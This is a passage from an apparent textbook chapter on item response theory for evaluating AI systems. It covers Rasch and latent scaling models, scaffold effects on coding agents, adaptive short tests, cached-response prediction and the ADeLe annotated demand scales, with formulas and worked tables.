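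In simulations, this version of the Rasch model recovered item difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, with a typical error below 0.05 logits. The version with right-or-wrong scores needed at least 64 test-takers to do about as well. With discrimination added, the first version's typical error stayed below 0.7 for any number of test-takers, while the right-or-wrong version needed 128 to come close.

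These simulations are a best case because the Rasch model generated the data. If each probability is exactly σ(θ − b), the analyst can work out every question's difficulty from one test-taker of known ability. When the test-takers are real AI systems, two of them could easily share an unusual weakness in algebra, and the analyst would then overestimate the difficulty of every algebra question.

A developer could use the straight line to forecast the ability of a model still in training, by testing several early checkpoints and extending the line to the planned amount of compute. This might work well, but it requires answers from earlier versions of the same model, which outside evaluators rarely have. It also predicts the model's ability at the end of pre-training. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions and to reason, and they may let it use more computation for each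 answer. *Item Response Scaling Laws* includes a test of scaling the computation used per answer, but describes it as preliminary.

### Size, training data and family

A single figure for compute hides how the developer divided it between the size of the model and the amount of training data. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use both, and give each model four abilities instead of one. They also let families of models differ. For each skill, their equation is

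θ = α + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(size) × log(tokens).

The family effect α is the same for every member of a family, such as all the sizes of Qwen 2. It covers whatever the members share that the other terms leave out, such as training data quality. Across families, α has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each skill. Each benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of the four skills, with a floor for guessing on multiple-choice benchmarks.

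Cai and colleagues fitted this model to the scores of 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They gave each skill a clear meaning by tying it to a benchmark that measures only that skill. These benchmarks test competition mathematics, following precise instructions, common-sense sentence completion, and logical and linguistic puzzles. The table gives the weights for the natural logarithms of size, in billions of parameters, and training data, in trillions of tokens.

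| | Mathematics | Instructions | Common sense | Logic and language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log of size | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Log of tokens | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Product of the two | 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

Mathematical skill depends more on the amount of training data, while common sense depends more on model size. Suppose one model has 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and another has 70 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Both used the same compute, so a formula based on compute alone gives them the same ability. With these weights and equal family effects, the smaller model is 0.9 units better at mathematics and the larger one is 1.2 units better at common sense.

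Families also differ a great deal. If we leave out the small product term, a model from a family one standard deviation above average at mathematics does as well as an average-family model with 2.3 times as many parameters and 2.3 times as much training data, which takes about five times the compute. An evaluator who knows the size and training data of a model from a new family therefore still has to allow for a large, unknown family effect.

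Cai and colleagues estimate the family effect from other members of the family. They held out some of the larger models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, and predicted their benchmark scores from training data that included smaller models from the same families. For each score, they calculated a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and nearly all of the ranges did. Most of the ranges were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) were much wider.

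This is better evidence than an AUC, because a forecast that was too high for every model would have missed many of the true scores. But it applies only to new members of known families. With no tested relatives, the best estimate of α is 0, and the ranges would have to widen to allow for a standard deviation of 1 in every skill.

The definition of a family also matters. Cai and colleagues place a fine-tuned model in a different family from its base model because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. For example, the chat versions of Yi 1.5 were clearly better at following instructions than the base versions but differed little in the other three skills. A developer who has tested only the base versions would therefore have little basis for predicting how well the chat versions follow instructions.

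### Twenty-four facts about each model

Stanford AIMS Lab's predictor uses 24 facts about each model and has an AUC of 0.848 for held-out models, but there is no baseline to compare this with. It is also unclear how new those models were.

The predictor first fits a model with several abilities per system to the response matrix, then learns to predict those abilities from the 24 facts. The test would have been too easy if the first step had used the held-out models' answers. Most likely it didn't, because the textbook calls these models unseen and holds out whole rows of the table. But it chose the rows at random, which would normally leave close relatives of many held-out models in the training data. A 13-billion-parameter model's abilities are much easier to predict when the training data includes the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

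The predictor's AUC is 0.848 for held-out models and 0.804 for held-out items. For a held-out model, it has good estimates of the item parameters because other models have answered the same questions, but for a held-out item it has to estimate them from the item's text. Difficulty influences AUC more than ability does, so we would expect a higher AUC for held-out models even if the 24 facts were nearly useless. The gap therefore doesn't show that ability is easier to predict than difficulty.

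The facts can also affect AUC in a way that a Rasch ability can't. A system with several abilities may be better at code than at history, and a fact such as heavy training on code could raise its predicted scores on code items relative to history items. Some of the 0.848 may therefore come from predicting a model's strengths well, but the textbook doesn't separate this from the effect of difficulty.

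### Language model plus scaffold

On agentic benchmarks, the two most obvious facts about a system are which language model it uses and which scaffold. Ge and colleagues give each of them an ability of its own and add the two together:

θ = θ_model + θ_scaffold.

A latent regression can use the names of a system's language model and scaffold as its facts. Each model and each scaffold has its own column, and a system gets a 1 in the two columns that apply to it and a 0 in the rest. The analyst doesn't need to know the model's size or the scaffold's design, which helps when companies keep these secret.

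In the fit to all four coding benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.61, the scaffold Terminus 2 has −0.49, and the scaffold ForgeCode has 0.77. Adding the model and scaffold values gives Opus 4.5 a predicted ability of 2.12 in Terminus 2 and 3.38 in ForgeCode. On a GSO task of average difficulty (b = 2.91), its predicted chance of success is 31% in Terminus 2 and 62% in ForgeCode, so the choice of scaffold doubles the predicted success rate.

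To test the method, Ge and colleagues held out combinations of language models and scaffolds whose parts had each appeared separately in the training data. They compared the method's predictions with those of a baseline that predicts each task's average success rate for every agent, and with those of an oracle that had access to the held-out answers.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
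| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Language model plus scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Oracle | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The method closes 80% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified and 88% on Terminal-Bench. These gains are evidence about ability because, within a single agent, the baseline ranks tasks in almost the same order as the Rasch model. The method could beat the baseline by this much only if the AUC also compares answers from different agents.

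AUC is less useful for choosing between formulas. Ge and colleagues also tried setting an agent's ability to the higher or the lower of its two parts instead of their sum. On held-out answers from agents already in the data, the sum had an AUC of 0.939 and both alternatives had 0.937. Yet the formulas have very different practical implications: if only the higher part counts, for example, improving a weak scaffold would not raise the ability of an agent with a strong language model.

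Ge and colleagues also measured the error in ability directly, for 30 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts made before the agents had attempted any tasks differed from the abilities estimated on the full benchmark by 0.79 logits on average. Estimates that started with almost no prior information needed about ten randomly chosen tasks to become equally accurate. A forecast from the two names is therefore a useful starting point for a short test.

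An error of 0.79 logits is small compared with the range of language model abilities in the study, from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it is larger than the gaps between the top three models, which were within 0.33 logits of each other. For an agent with a 50% chance of solving a task, an error of this size would give a forecast of 31% or 69%. The method can therefore distinguish a strong combination from a weak one, but it can't reliably rank two strong ones.

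Many scaffold ability estimates are also uncertain. In the fit to all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. If a scaffold has run with only one language model, we can't tell from its results how much of the agent's success came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Ge and colleagues note that such scaffolds tend to get high ability estimates when they were paired with a capable language model.

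The language model abilities seem more reliable. Terminal-Bench's developers ran every language model in the same scaffold, and abilities estimated from those runs alone correlated at 0.974 with those from the additive formula. But the average language model on that benchmark had run in only three scaffolds, so this is a limited test of whether the two parts can simply be added. Ge and colleagues warn that the formula may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. A model might then do well in its own scaffold and worse than the sum predicts in any other.

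This system has no ability estimate for a new language model, because the model's column was empty in the training data. The analyst can only give it the average ability of other language models or predict its ability from facts such as compute. Ge and colleagues left agents with unseen language models or scaffolds out of their tests for this reason.

### Missing facts and identical facts

The developers of many leading systems keep the facts that these regressions need secret. In Truong and colleagues' list, the training compute is unknown for every Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 model. The compute formula was therefore fitted almost entirely to models whose developers publish more, and an evaluator can't apply it to the others without guessing their compute. With Cai and colleagues' weights, misjudging the amount of training data by a factor of two shifts the forecast of mathematical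 skill by about half a unit, which is half the standard deviation between families.

Even complete figures for a model's size and pre-training would leave out changes that developers make afterwards, which can alter its behaviour considerably. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) list routine training, deliberate fine-tuning and accidental exposure to the test material as reasons benchmark performance changes when developers update a model.

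Truong and colleagues estimated the ability of four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on AIR-Bench, where higher ability means the model handles more of the unsafe requests appropriately. They date version 0125 to January 2023 and conclude that safety improved until June of that year and then declined. But OpenAI released that version in January 2024, so it belongs at the end of the sequence.

| Version | Release | Ability on AIR-Bench |
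| --- | --- | --- |
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 |
| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 |
| 0125 | January 2024 | −0.63 |

With the versions in the correct order, ability rises slightly and then falls twice, by 1.62 logits in total. The probability of an appropriate response to a request of difficulty b = 0 drops from 73% to 35%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since even 100 answers would give a standard error of only about 0.2 logits, and the benchmark has more than 5,000 questions. OpenAI may have made the later versions less cautious on purpose, because users complain when a model refuses harmless requests.

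OpenAI hasn't published the compute or size of any of these versions. If they all started from the same pre-trained model, which seems likely, a regression on size and pre-training compute would predict the same ability for all four. Adding the release date could make the forecast worse. If newer models in the reference population are usually more able, the regression would predict that the January 2024 version was the best of the four, but it was the worst on this benchmark.

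## Estimating ability from a short first test

A short test could probably have distinguished the four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The formula derived below gives a standard error of about 0.32 logits for each version's ability estimate after 40 well-chosen requests from AIR-Bench. The gap between the best and worst versions is 1.62 logits.

An evaluator can combine such a test with the facts known beforehand, which supply the prior.

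### Combining a prior with the first answers

Suppose the facts give a new system a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the analyst already knows the difficulties of the items. Under the Rasch model, the likelihood after n answers is

L(θ) = Πⱼ pⱼ^yⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)^(1 − yⱼ), where pⱼ = σ(θ − bⱼ).

Here yⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The posterior is proportional to L(θ) × exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2s²). To find the most probable ability, the analyst takes the logarithm and sets its derivative to zero, which gives

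Σⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ) = (θ − μ) / s².

The left side is the number of right answers minus the number we expect from a system with ability θ. If a system does better than we expect at the prior mean μ, the estimate rises from μ until the two sides are equal. A narrow prior (small s) keeps the estimate close to μ, while a wide one hardly affects it.

Without a prior, the right side is zero, and the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. No finite ability satisfies this if the system gets every item correct or every item wrong, which often happens in the first few items. Adding a prior keeps the estimate finite even in these cases.

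### How much an answer is worth

Fisher information measures how much an item adds to the precision (1/variance) of the ability estimate. For the Rasch model it is

I(θ) = p(1 − p).

This comes from differentiating the log-likelihood twice. The first derivative for one item is y − p, and the second is −p(1 − p), so an item with a larger p(1 − p) gives the likelihood a sharper peak. The earlier rough calculations for item difficulty used the same quantity, because the Rasch model depends only on θ − b.

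| Chance of success | Information | Items needed to match one at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 25 |

An item that the system is almost certain to solve is nearly worthless, because we already know what the answer will be.

Under local independence, information adds across items. If the system has an even chance of answering each of n items correctly, the total information is n/4 and the standard error is 1/√(n/4) = 2/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many items. The standard error is 0.5 logits with 16 such items and 0.2 with 100.

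We can also measure the prior's strength in test items. A prior with standard deviation s has precision 1/s², which equals the n/4 from n well-targeted items when n = 4/s². A prior with a standard deviation of 1 therefore counts as much as four such items, one with 0.5 as much as 16, and one with 0.25 as much as 64. The combined estimate is roughly a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate from the answers alone, with the prior counting as 4/s² items.

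In the earlier example, facts that explained 75% of the variance in ability gave s = 0.5. Such facts would be hard to find for a new system, and 16 answers give as much information about its ability. A good prior therefore saves a lot of money only if each item is expensive to run.

In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the probability of a correct answer. At p = 0.5, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as an item with a discrimination of 1, and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 gives a quarter as much.

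### One system through five answers

Adaptive testing uses Fisher information to choose the next item. Under the Rasch model, the most informative unused item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

Suppose our prior for a new system's ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the item bank contains an item at any difficulty we want. The system gets the first two items right, the third wrong, the fourth right and the fifth wrong.

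| Item | Difficulty b | Answer | Estimated θ | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Right | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.74 | Wrong | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.45 | Right | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.70 | Wrong | 0.48 | 0.67 |

After the first answer, the estimate is the solution of 1 − σ(θ) = θ, which is 0.40. (This is the peak of the posterior. The opening section gave the mean, which is 0.41.) The second item therefore has b = 0.40, and the test continues in the same way.

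The five answers alone give an ability estimate of 0.87, with a standard error of 0.92. The prior counts as much as four items, so the answers get five ninths of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.87 × 5/9 ≈ 0.48.

Five answers don't narrow the forecast much. On a benchmark whose items all have b = 0, the middle 95% of expected scores ran from 12% to 88% before the test and from 30% to 86% after it. If the ability estimate stayed at 0.48, 50 well-targeted answers would narrow the range to 49% to 73%.

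The raw score on an adaptive test is a poor measure of ability. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025), which describes a testing system for students, notes that the share of right answers approaches 50% for everyone if the item pool is large and varied enough. Stronger test-takers reach that share on harder items, so the ability estimate depends heavily on knowing how hard the items are.

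### Adaptive tests of coding agents

Ge and colleagues tried adaptive testing on the 30 combinations of language model and scaffold that they had held out of SWE-bench Verified. The task difficulties came from ordinary calibration. They compared three methods:

- random tasks, starting from a very wide prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3
- the most informative task at each step, starting from the same wide prior
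- the most informative task at each step, starting from the sum of the language model's and the scaffold's abilities, with a prior as wide as the typical error of such forecasts

The third method's starting forecast was off by 0.79 logits on average, and random selection needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy (see the previous section). After about 40 tasks, all three methods were about equally accurate.

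These results fit the formulas fairly well. If the errors are roughly normal, a mean error of 0.79 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1, so the forecast provided about as much information as four well-targeted tasks. Random selection probably needed ten because many SWE-bench tasks are far too easy or too hard for any given agent. After 40 well-targeted tasks, a prior as informative as four more would reduce the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.30.

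If each task costs at most $1, the forecast saves at most $10, and even a 40-task test costs at most $40. For SWE-bench Verified, running a short test therefore makes more sense than putting much effort into refining the prior. For an agent built on a completely new language model, the test would have to start from a much wider prior.

Calibrating a short test still requires some agents to run the full benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) shortens agent benchmarks with a simpler rule, which keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, between 30% and 70%. It reports that five to ten agents must run the full benchmark before the shortened test becomes reliable, and about 15 before its comparisons stay stable. The rule fails on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only about four tasks fall within that range.

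### Short tests of language models

Calibration data are more plentiful for language models without scaffolds. Hofmann and colleagues tested their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models at 61 to 94 training checkpoints per model, using item parameters measured from the 102 reference models. They compared the adaptive tests with random sets of items, and scored the random sets both by plain accuracy and by estimated ability.

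The first measure was the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another benchmark of the same capability. The second was how much the result varied between neighbouring points in training, relative to its total change. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Measure and method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in rank: accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
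| Error in rank: ability, random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Error in rank: ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Jumps: accuracy, random items | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Jumps: ability, random items | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Jumps: ability, adaptive items | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability instead of accuracy accounts for most of the improvement in predicted rank. Adaptive selection accounts for most of the improvement in stability, except with ten items. Ten adaptively selected items predict rank slightly better than 100 random items scored by ability. With 500 items, the choice of items makes almost no difference to the rank.

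Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions. A 100-question test drawn from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection. Such questions have low discrimination and therefore little Fisher information, so adaptive selection rarely includes them.

A test can also stop when the estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried this at different points in one model's training, using HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion. They stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

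Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used a similar stopping rule with a much larger reference population, more than 3,000 language models. They calibrated three-parameter item response models on 90% of the language models and tested the other 10%. Each test had at least 30 items and normally stopped when the standard error reached 0.1. On HellaSwag, the tests used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items, and the resulting ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157. With 100 random items, the average difference was 0.240.

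The formula 2/√n gives a standard error of 0.31 for 41 Rasch items, so the test must have used items with an average discrimination of about 3 or more to reach 0.1. A standard error of 0.1 should mean a mean absolute error of about 0.08. The actual error was almost twice that on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, another test of common sense, but it was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A short test can therefore be less precise than its stated standard error, probably because the item parameters are themselves estimates.

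An adaptive test that selects items for high discrimination will tend to choose items whose discrimination is overestimated. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted two-parameter models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then split the language models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked the same items in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items' discrimination in the second half was only 28% of what it was in the first. Adding priors that discourage extreme item parameters raised the figure to 68%.

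Using these priors, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three quarters of the language models and tested the rest, across 20 random splits. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks. As with the coding agents, adaptive selection helps most when the test is very short.

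For 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of language models, a 40-item test could distinguish the two models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. One such test may not be enough, since the evaluator may have to try several benchmarks to find one on which the models differ.

### Savings in simulated tests

*Item Response Scaling Laws* reports that adaptive testing needed only 50 of 37,682 questions to estimate a new model's ability reliably. Truong and colleagues compared adaptive with random question selection by simulating 200 test-takers, with abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution and a limit of 400 questions each. The target was 95% reliability, meaning that measurement error accounts for 5% of the variance in the estimated abilities. Adaptive testing reached the target with 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and 86% fewer in the best case.

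On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test reportedly reached 95% reliability with surprisingly few questions, 31 from a bank of 5,236. A Rasch item provides at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 items leave an error variance of at least 0.13. If abilities have a variance of 1, reliability is then at most about 89%. The estimated abilities must have been much more spread out than the true ones for the calculation to give 95%. The reduction in questions relative to random selection is probably a better guide than the figure of 31, but it is also a best case, because artificial test-takers fit the Rasch model perfectly.

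Truong and colleagues also ran a check with real answers. For each dataset, they left one language model out of the calibration and scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions. In the three datasets they plot, the ability estimates from these sets were spread around the value from the full dataset. The average scores formed separate clusters for the easy and hard sets, and neither cluster contained the true value.

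### Predicting scores on other benchmarks

Most of these tests predict a system's result on the benchmark that supplied the questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a short test predicts results on other tasks. Its dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks.

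In each of 20 random splits, they estimated the item parameters on 55 models and treated the other ten as new. Their item response model gives each system a general ability, which affects performance on every item, and three narrower abilities. The prior for a new system is a normal distribution whose means and correlations are those of the 55 models' abilities. The next test item is the one that should most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions for the target tasks.

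After 16 items, predicted scores on 112 tasks that the new models hadn't attempted were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 items, the error was still between 5 and 6 points. Some of this error would remain even with perfect ability estimates, because each task's measured score came from 128 held-out items, and chance alone can move such a score by up to about 3.5 points on average. The rest of the error probably reflects strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks that four abilities can't describe.

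Some items also use far more tokens than others. A question about a long, messy table can use 60 times as many as a short question about world religions. So Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's information by the average number of tokens the 55 models had used on it. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens didn't work well, because many of them carry little information.

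These results apply most directly to models that answer without extended reasoning, because Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main analysis. A preliminary test suggested that the method works for reasoning models too. Because the splits were random, the 55 models could also include close relatives of a "new" model.

### Comparing a system's answers with stored ones

A right-or-wrong score discards much of what an answer contains. Two models that choose the same wrong option on a medical question may have similar training, for example, and may therefore get similar scores on the whole exam. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* uses this kind of similarity to predict scores without item difficulties. The method has four steps:

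1. Put a few benchmark questions to the new system and look up the reference models' stored answers to them.
2. Turn each answer into numbers, using a text embedding for free text or a code for the chosen option in a multiple-choice question.
3. Calculate how different each pair of models' answers are, and place the models as points in an eight-dimensional space so that the distances between them match these differences.
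4. Fit a linear regression from the reference models' positions to their known benchmark scores, and apply it to the new system's position.

The experiments covered up to 95 language models on four tasks from HELM-Lite, a smaller version of HELM. One model family was held out at a time, so none of the reference models came from the new system's family. The table gives the mean error in percentage points for MedQA (medical exam questions) and MATH (competition problems), averaged over 1,024 random sets of questions.

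| Method | MedQA, 1 question | 4 | 16 | 64 | MATH, 1 question | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of the reference models | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| New system's score on the questions | 42.9 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Rasch model | 38.4 | 15.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 31.1 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Stored answers | 11.7 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
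| Stored answers and Rasch model | 11.7 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

Stored answers help most when the test has only one to four questions. With 64 questions, the Rasch model is slightly better than stored answers on MedQA and much better on MATH. But on the translation task, where answers get partial scores, its error is still 12.8 points after 64 questions, compared with 1.6 for stored answers.

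The comparison is probably unfair to the Rasch model when there are very few questions. After one MedQA question, its error is 38.4 points, about three times the error from ignoring the new system and predicting the average. A reasonable prior would have prevented this by letting a single answer move the estimate only slightly, so the Rasch model seems to have had little or no prior. Some of the advantage of stored answers may therefore come simply from knowing how the reference models scored.

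The figures are consistent with the formula for how many items a prior is worth. Near even odds, a mean error of 13.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.66 logits, which the formula equates to about nine well-targeted items. The Rasch model overtakes the average somewhere between 4 and 16 questions. On MATH, where scores vary more, the average is worth fewer items, and the Rasch model overtakes it by the fourth question.

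*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) applies a similar idea to stored records of agents' work on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. It compares the results with those of an adaptive item response test that covers only some of the tasks. It converts an ability θ into a score on the full benchmark with a logistic curve, score ≈ σ(c₁θ + c₀), fitted to the reference systems' abilities and scores.

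### What errors in the difficulties do

All the item response tests described here used difficulties measured from other systems' answers, and the method based on stored answers uses no difficulties. Even Truong and colleagues, whose question generator works from predicted difficulties, calibrated the generated questions on the answers of 27 language models before using the questions to estimate abilities. None of these experiments shows how well a short test works when difficulties are only predicted from the items' content, but we can derive much of the answer.

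As noted earlier, running more items can't correct an error that all the predicted difficulties share. The Rasch formula shows why. If every difficulty is 0.5 logits too low, the analyst calculates the chance of success as

σ(θ − (b − 0.5)) = σ((θ + 0.5) − b).

The likelihood the analyst calculates at θ is therefore the correct likelihood at θ + 0.5, so its peak is always 0.5 too low.

A prior with the correct mean reduces this error at first. If s = 1, the estimate is about 0.25 too low after four well-targeted items and 0.48 too low after 100. As items are added, the analyst becomes more confident in the estimate even though its average error grows.

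How much an error in item difficulty matters depends on what the ability estimate is for. Suppose a system with ability 0.5 takes a test on which every item has b = 0, but the analyst believes that b = −0.5. The system gets about 62% right, so the analyst estimates its ability as 0. The forecast for more items of the same kind is still correct, because σ(0 − (−0.5)) = 62%. But the analyst will rank the system too low among systems with correctly measured abilities, and will predict 50% instead of 62% on another benchmark whose items have a correctly measured b of 0.

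Independent errors in b affect the estimate of θ far less. If the items carry about the same information, the resulting error in θ is roughly the average of the errors in b, which has a standard deviation of τ/√n when the typical error per item is τ. Adding the variance of this average to the usual sampling variance of 4/n gives a standard error of about √((4 + τ²)/n).

In the earlier example, features that explained about half the variance in difficulty left τ = 0.72. The table compares the typical error in the ability estimate for well-targeted items, with no prior.

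| Answers | Measured difficulties | Independent errors of 0.72 | Independent errors, and all difficulties 0.5 too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Predicted item difficulties can be almost as useful as measured ones, even if they seem poor for single items, as long as they are right on average. A test that uses them needs only about 13% more items to reach the same precision. If the average is wrong, however, going from 100 to 400 answers barely improves the ability estimate.

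*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) finds that AUC can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are poor. An analyst should compare predicted with measured difficulties on a sample of items instead of relying on AUC, and should check the average difference as well as the ranking.

Measured difficulties contain errors too, especially when few systems have attempted each item. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) notes that calibration directly affects the precision of an adaptive test. To account for these errors, *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) treats each difficulty as a distribution instead of a single number, so uncertainty about the items widens the range for each pupil's ability. *SecProbe* (2026), an adaptive test of coding agents on security vulnerabilities, also allows for uncertain calibration when it chooses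 tasks. It fixes its pool of 353 tasks and their parameters before testing six new agents, and each agent's answers change only the estimate of that agent's ability.

With predicted difficulties, the model would also need a term for the error that all the items share. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of an ability estimated from the answers alone can't fall below 0.5, however long the test is.

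## Measuring ability against annotated task demands

The short tests in the previous section place a new system on a scale set by other systems' answers. METR's time horizon doesn't need those answers because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues extend this idea to many kinds of difficulty in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They describe in advance what makes an item demanding, have a language model rate each item against that description, run the new system on the rated items, and find the level of demand at which its success rate drops.

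### From ratings to an ability profile

The descriptions are rubrics, one for each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared before in books or online) and volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the item. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, and the rubric gives three example items for each level. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four options gets 75.

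The method, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has six steps:

1. Collect the items. Zhou and colleagues took up to 500 from each of 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. After they removed items with doubtful answers and items that were hard to grade, 16,108 remained.
2. Rate every item on every scale. GPT-4o did this, producing 289,944 ratings.
3. Run the system on the items. They tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, none newer than January 2025.
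4. Take one scale at a time and group the items by level, keeping an item at level 3, for example, only if none of its other demands is above 3. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this leaves 3,785 items.
5. Fit a logistic curve to the system's success rates at the different levels, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. This is the system's characteristic curve.
6. Take the area under the curve as the system's ability on that scale.

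The area under the curve is usually close to θ, the level at which the system has a 50% chance of success. If the curve is σ(k(θ − x)), where x is the level and k the steepness, the area from zero upwards is ln(1 + e^(kθ)) / k. With k = 1 and θ = 4.3, this is 4.31. The difference is larger for weak systems. With k = 1 and θ = 1, the area is 1.31.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, so it should solve about half of the items at that level. Its average score on the 3,785 items is 62%, but this depends on how many hard items the set contains. If someone added 500 copies of each level-5 item, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability.

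The 18 abilities form the system's ability profile. In these profiles, knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at modelling other minds.

Profiles can explain scores that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scores 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative and logical reasoning are 4.5 and 4.3, well above the demands of a typical GSM8K item (2 and 1) but close to those of a typical hard OlymMATH item (around 4, and sometimes 5).

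### An item with two demands

The 2025 preprint gives the example of a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. The system should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels below the item's demand.

The paper's supplement converts such comparisons into a probability by calculating σ(ability − demand) for each scale and averaging the results. One option is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose system A has an ability of 5 in logic and 2 in science, while system B has 3.5 in both. An item requires level 3 in logic and level 4 in science. System A's values are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12, so its predicted chance of success is √(0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 32%. The table adds a second item that is harder in logic but requires little science.

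| System | Logic 3, science 4 | Logic 4, science 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: logic 5, science 2 | 32% | 73% |
| B: logic 3.5, science 3.5 | 48% | 59% |

System B is better on the first item and system A on the second. A model with one ability per system can't represent this.

The 32% is probably too high. If the system has to meet both demands, and succeeds at each independently, its chance is the product of the two probabilities, about 10%. The problem gets worse with all 18 scales. If system A exceeds the other 17 demands by four levels each and falls two short in science, the geometric mean is 87%, even though the item needs science that the system mostly lacks. The full formula also averages in a term for guessing, which is zero for a completely open-ended question, so the geometric mean, taken literally, predicts certain failure on such a question.

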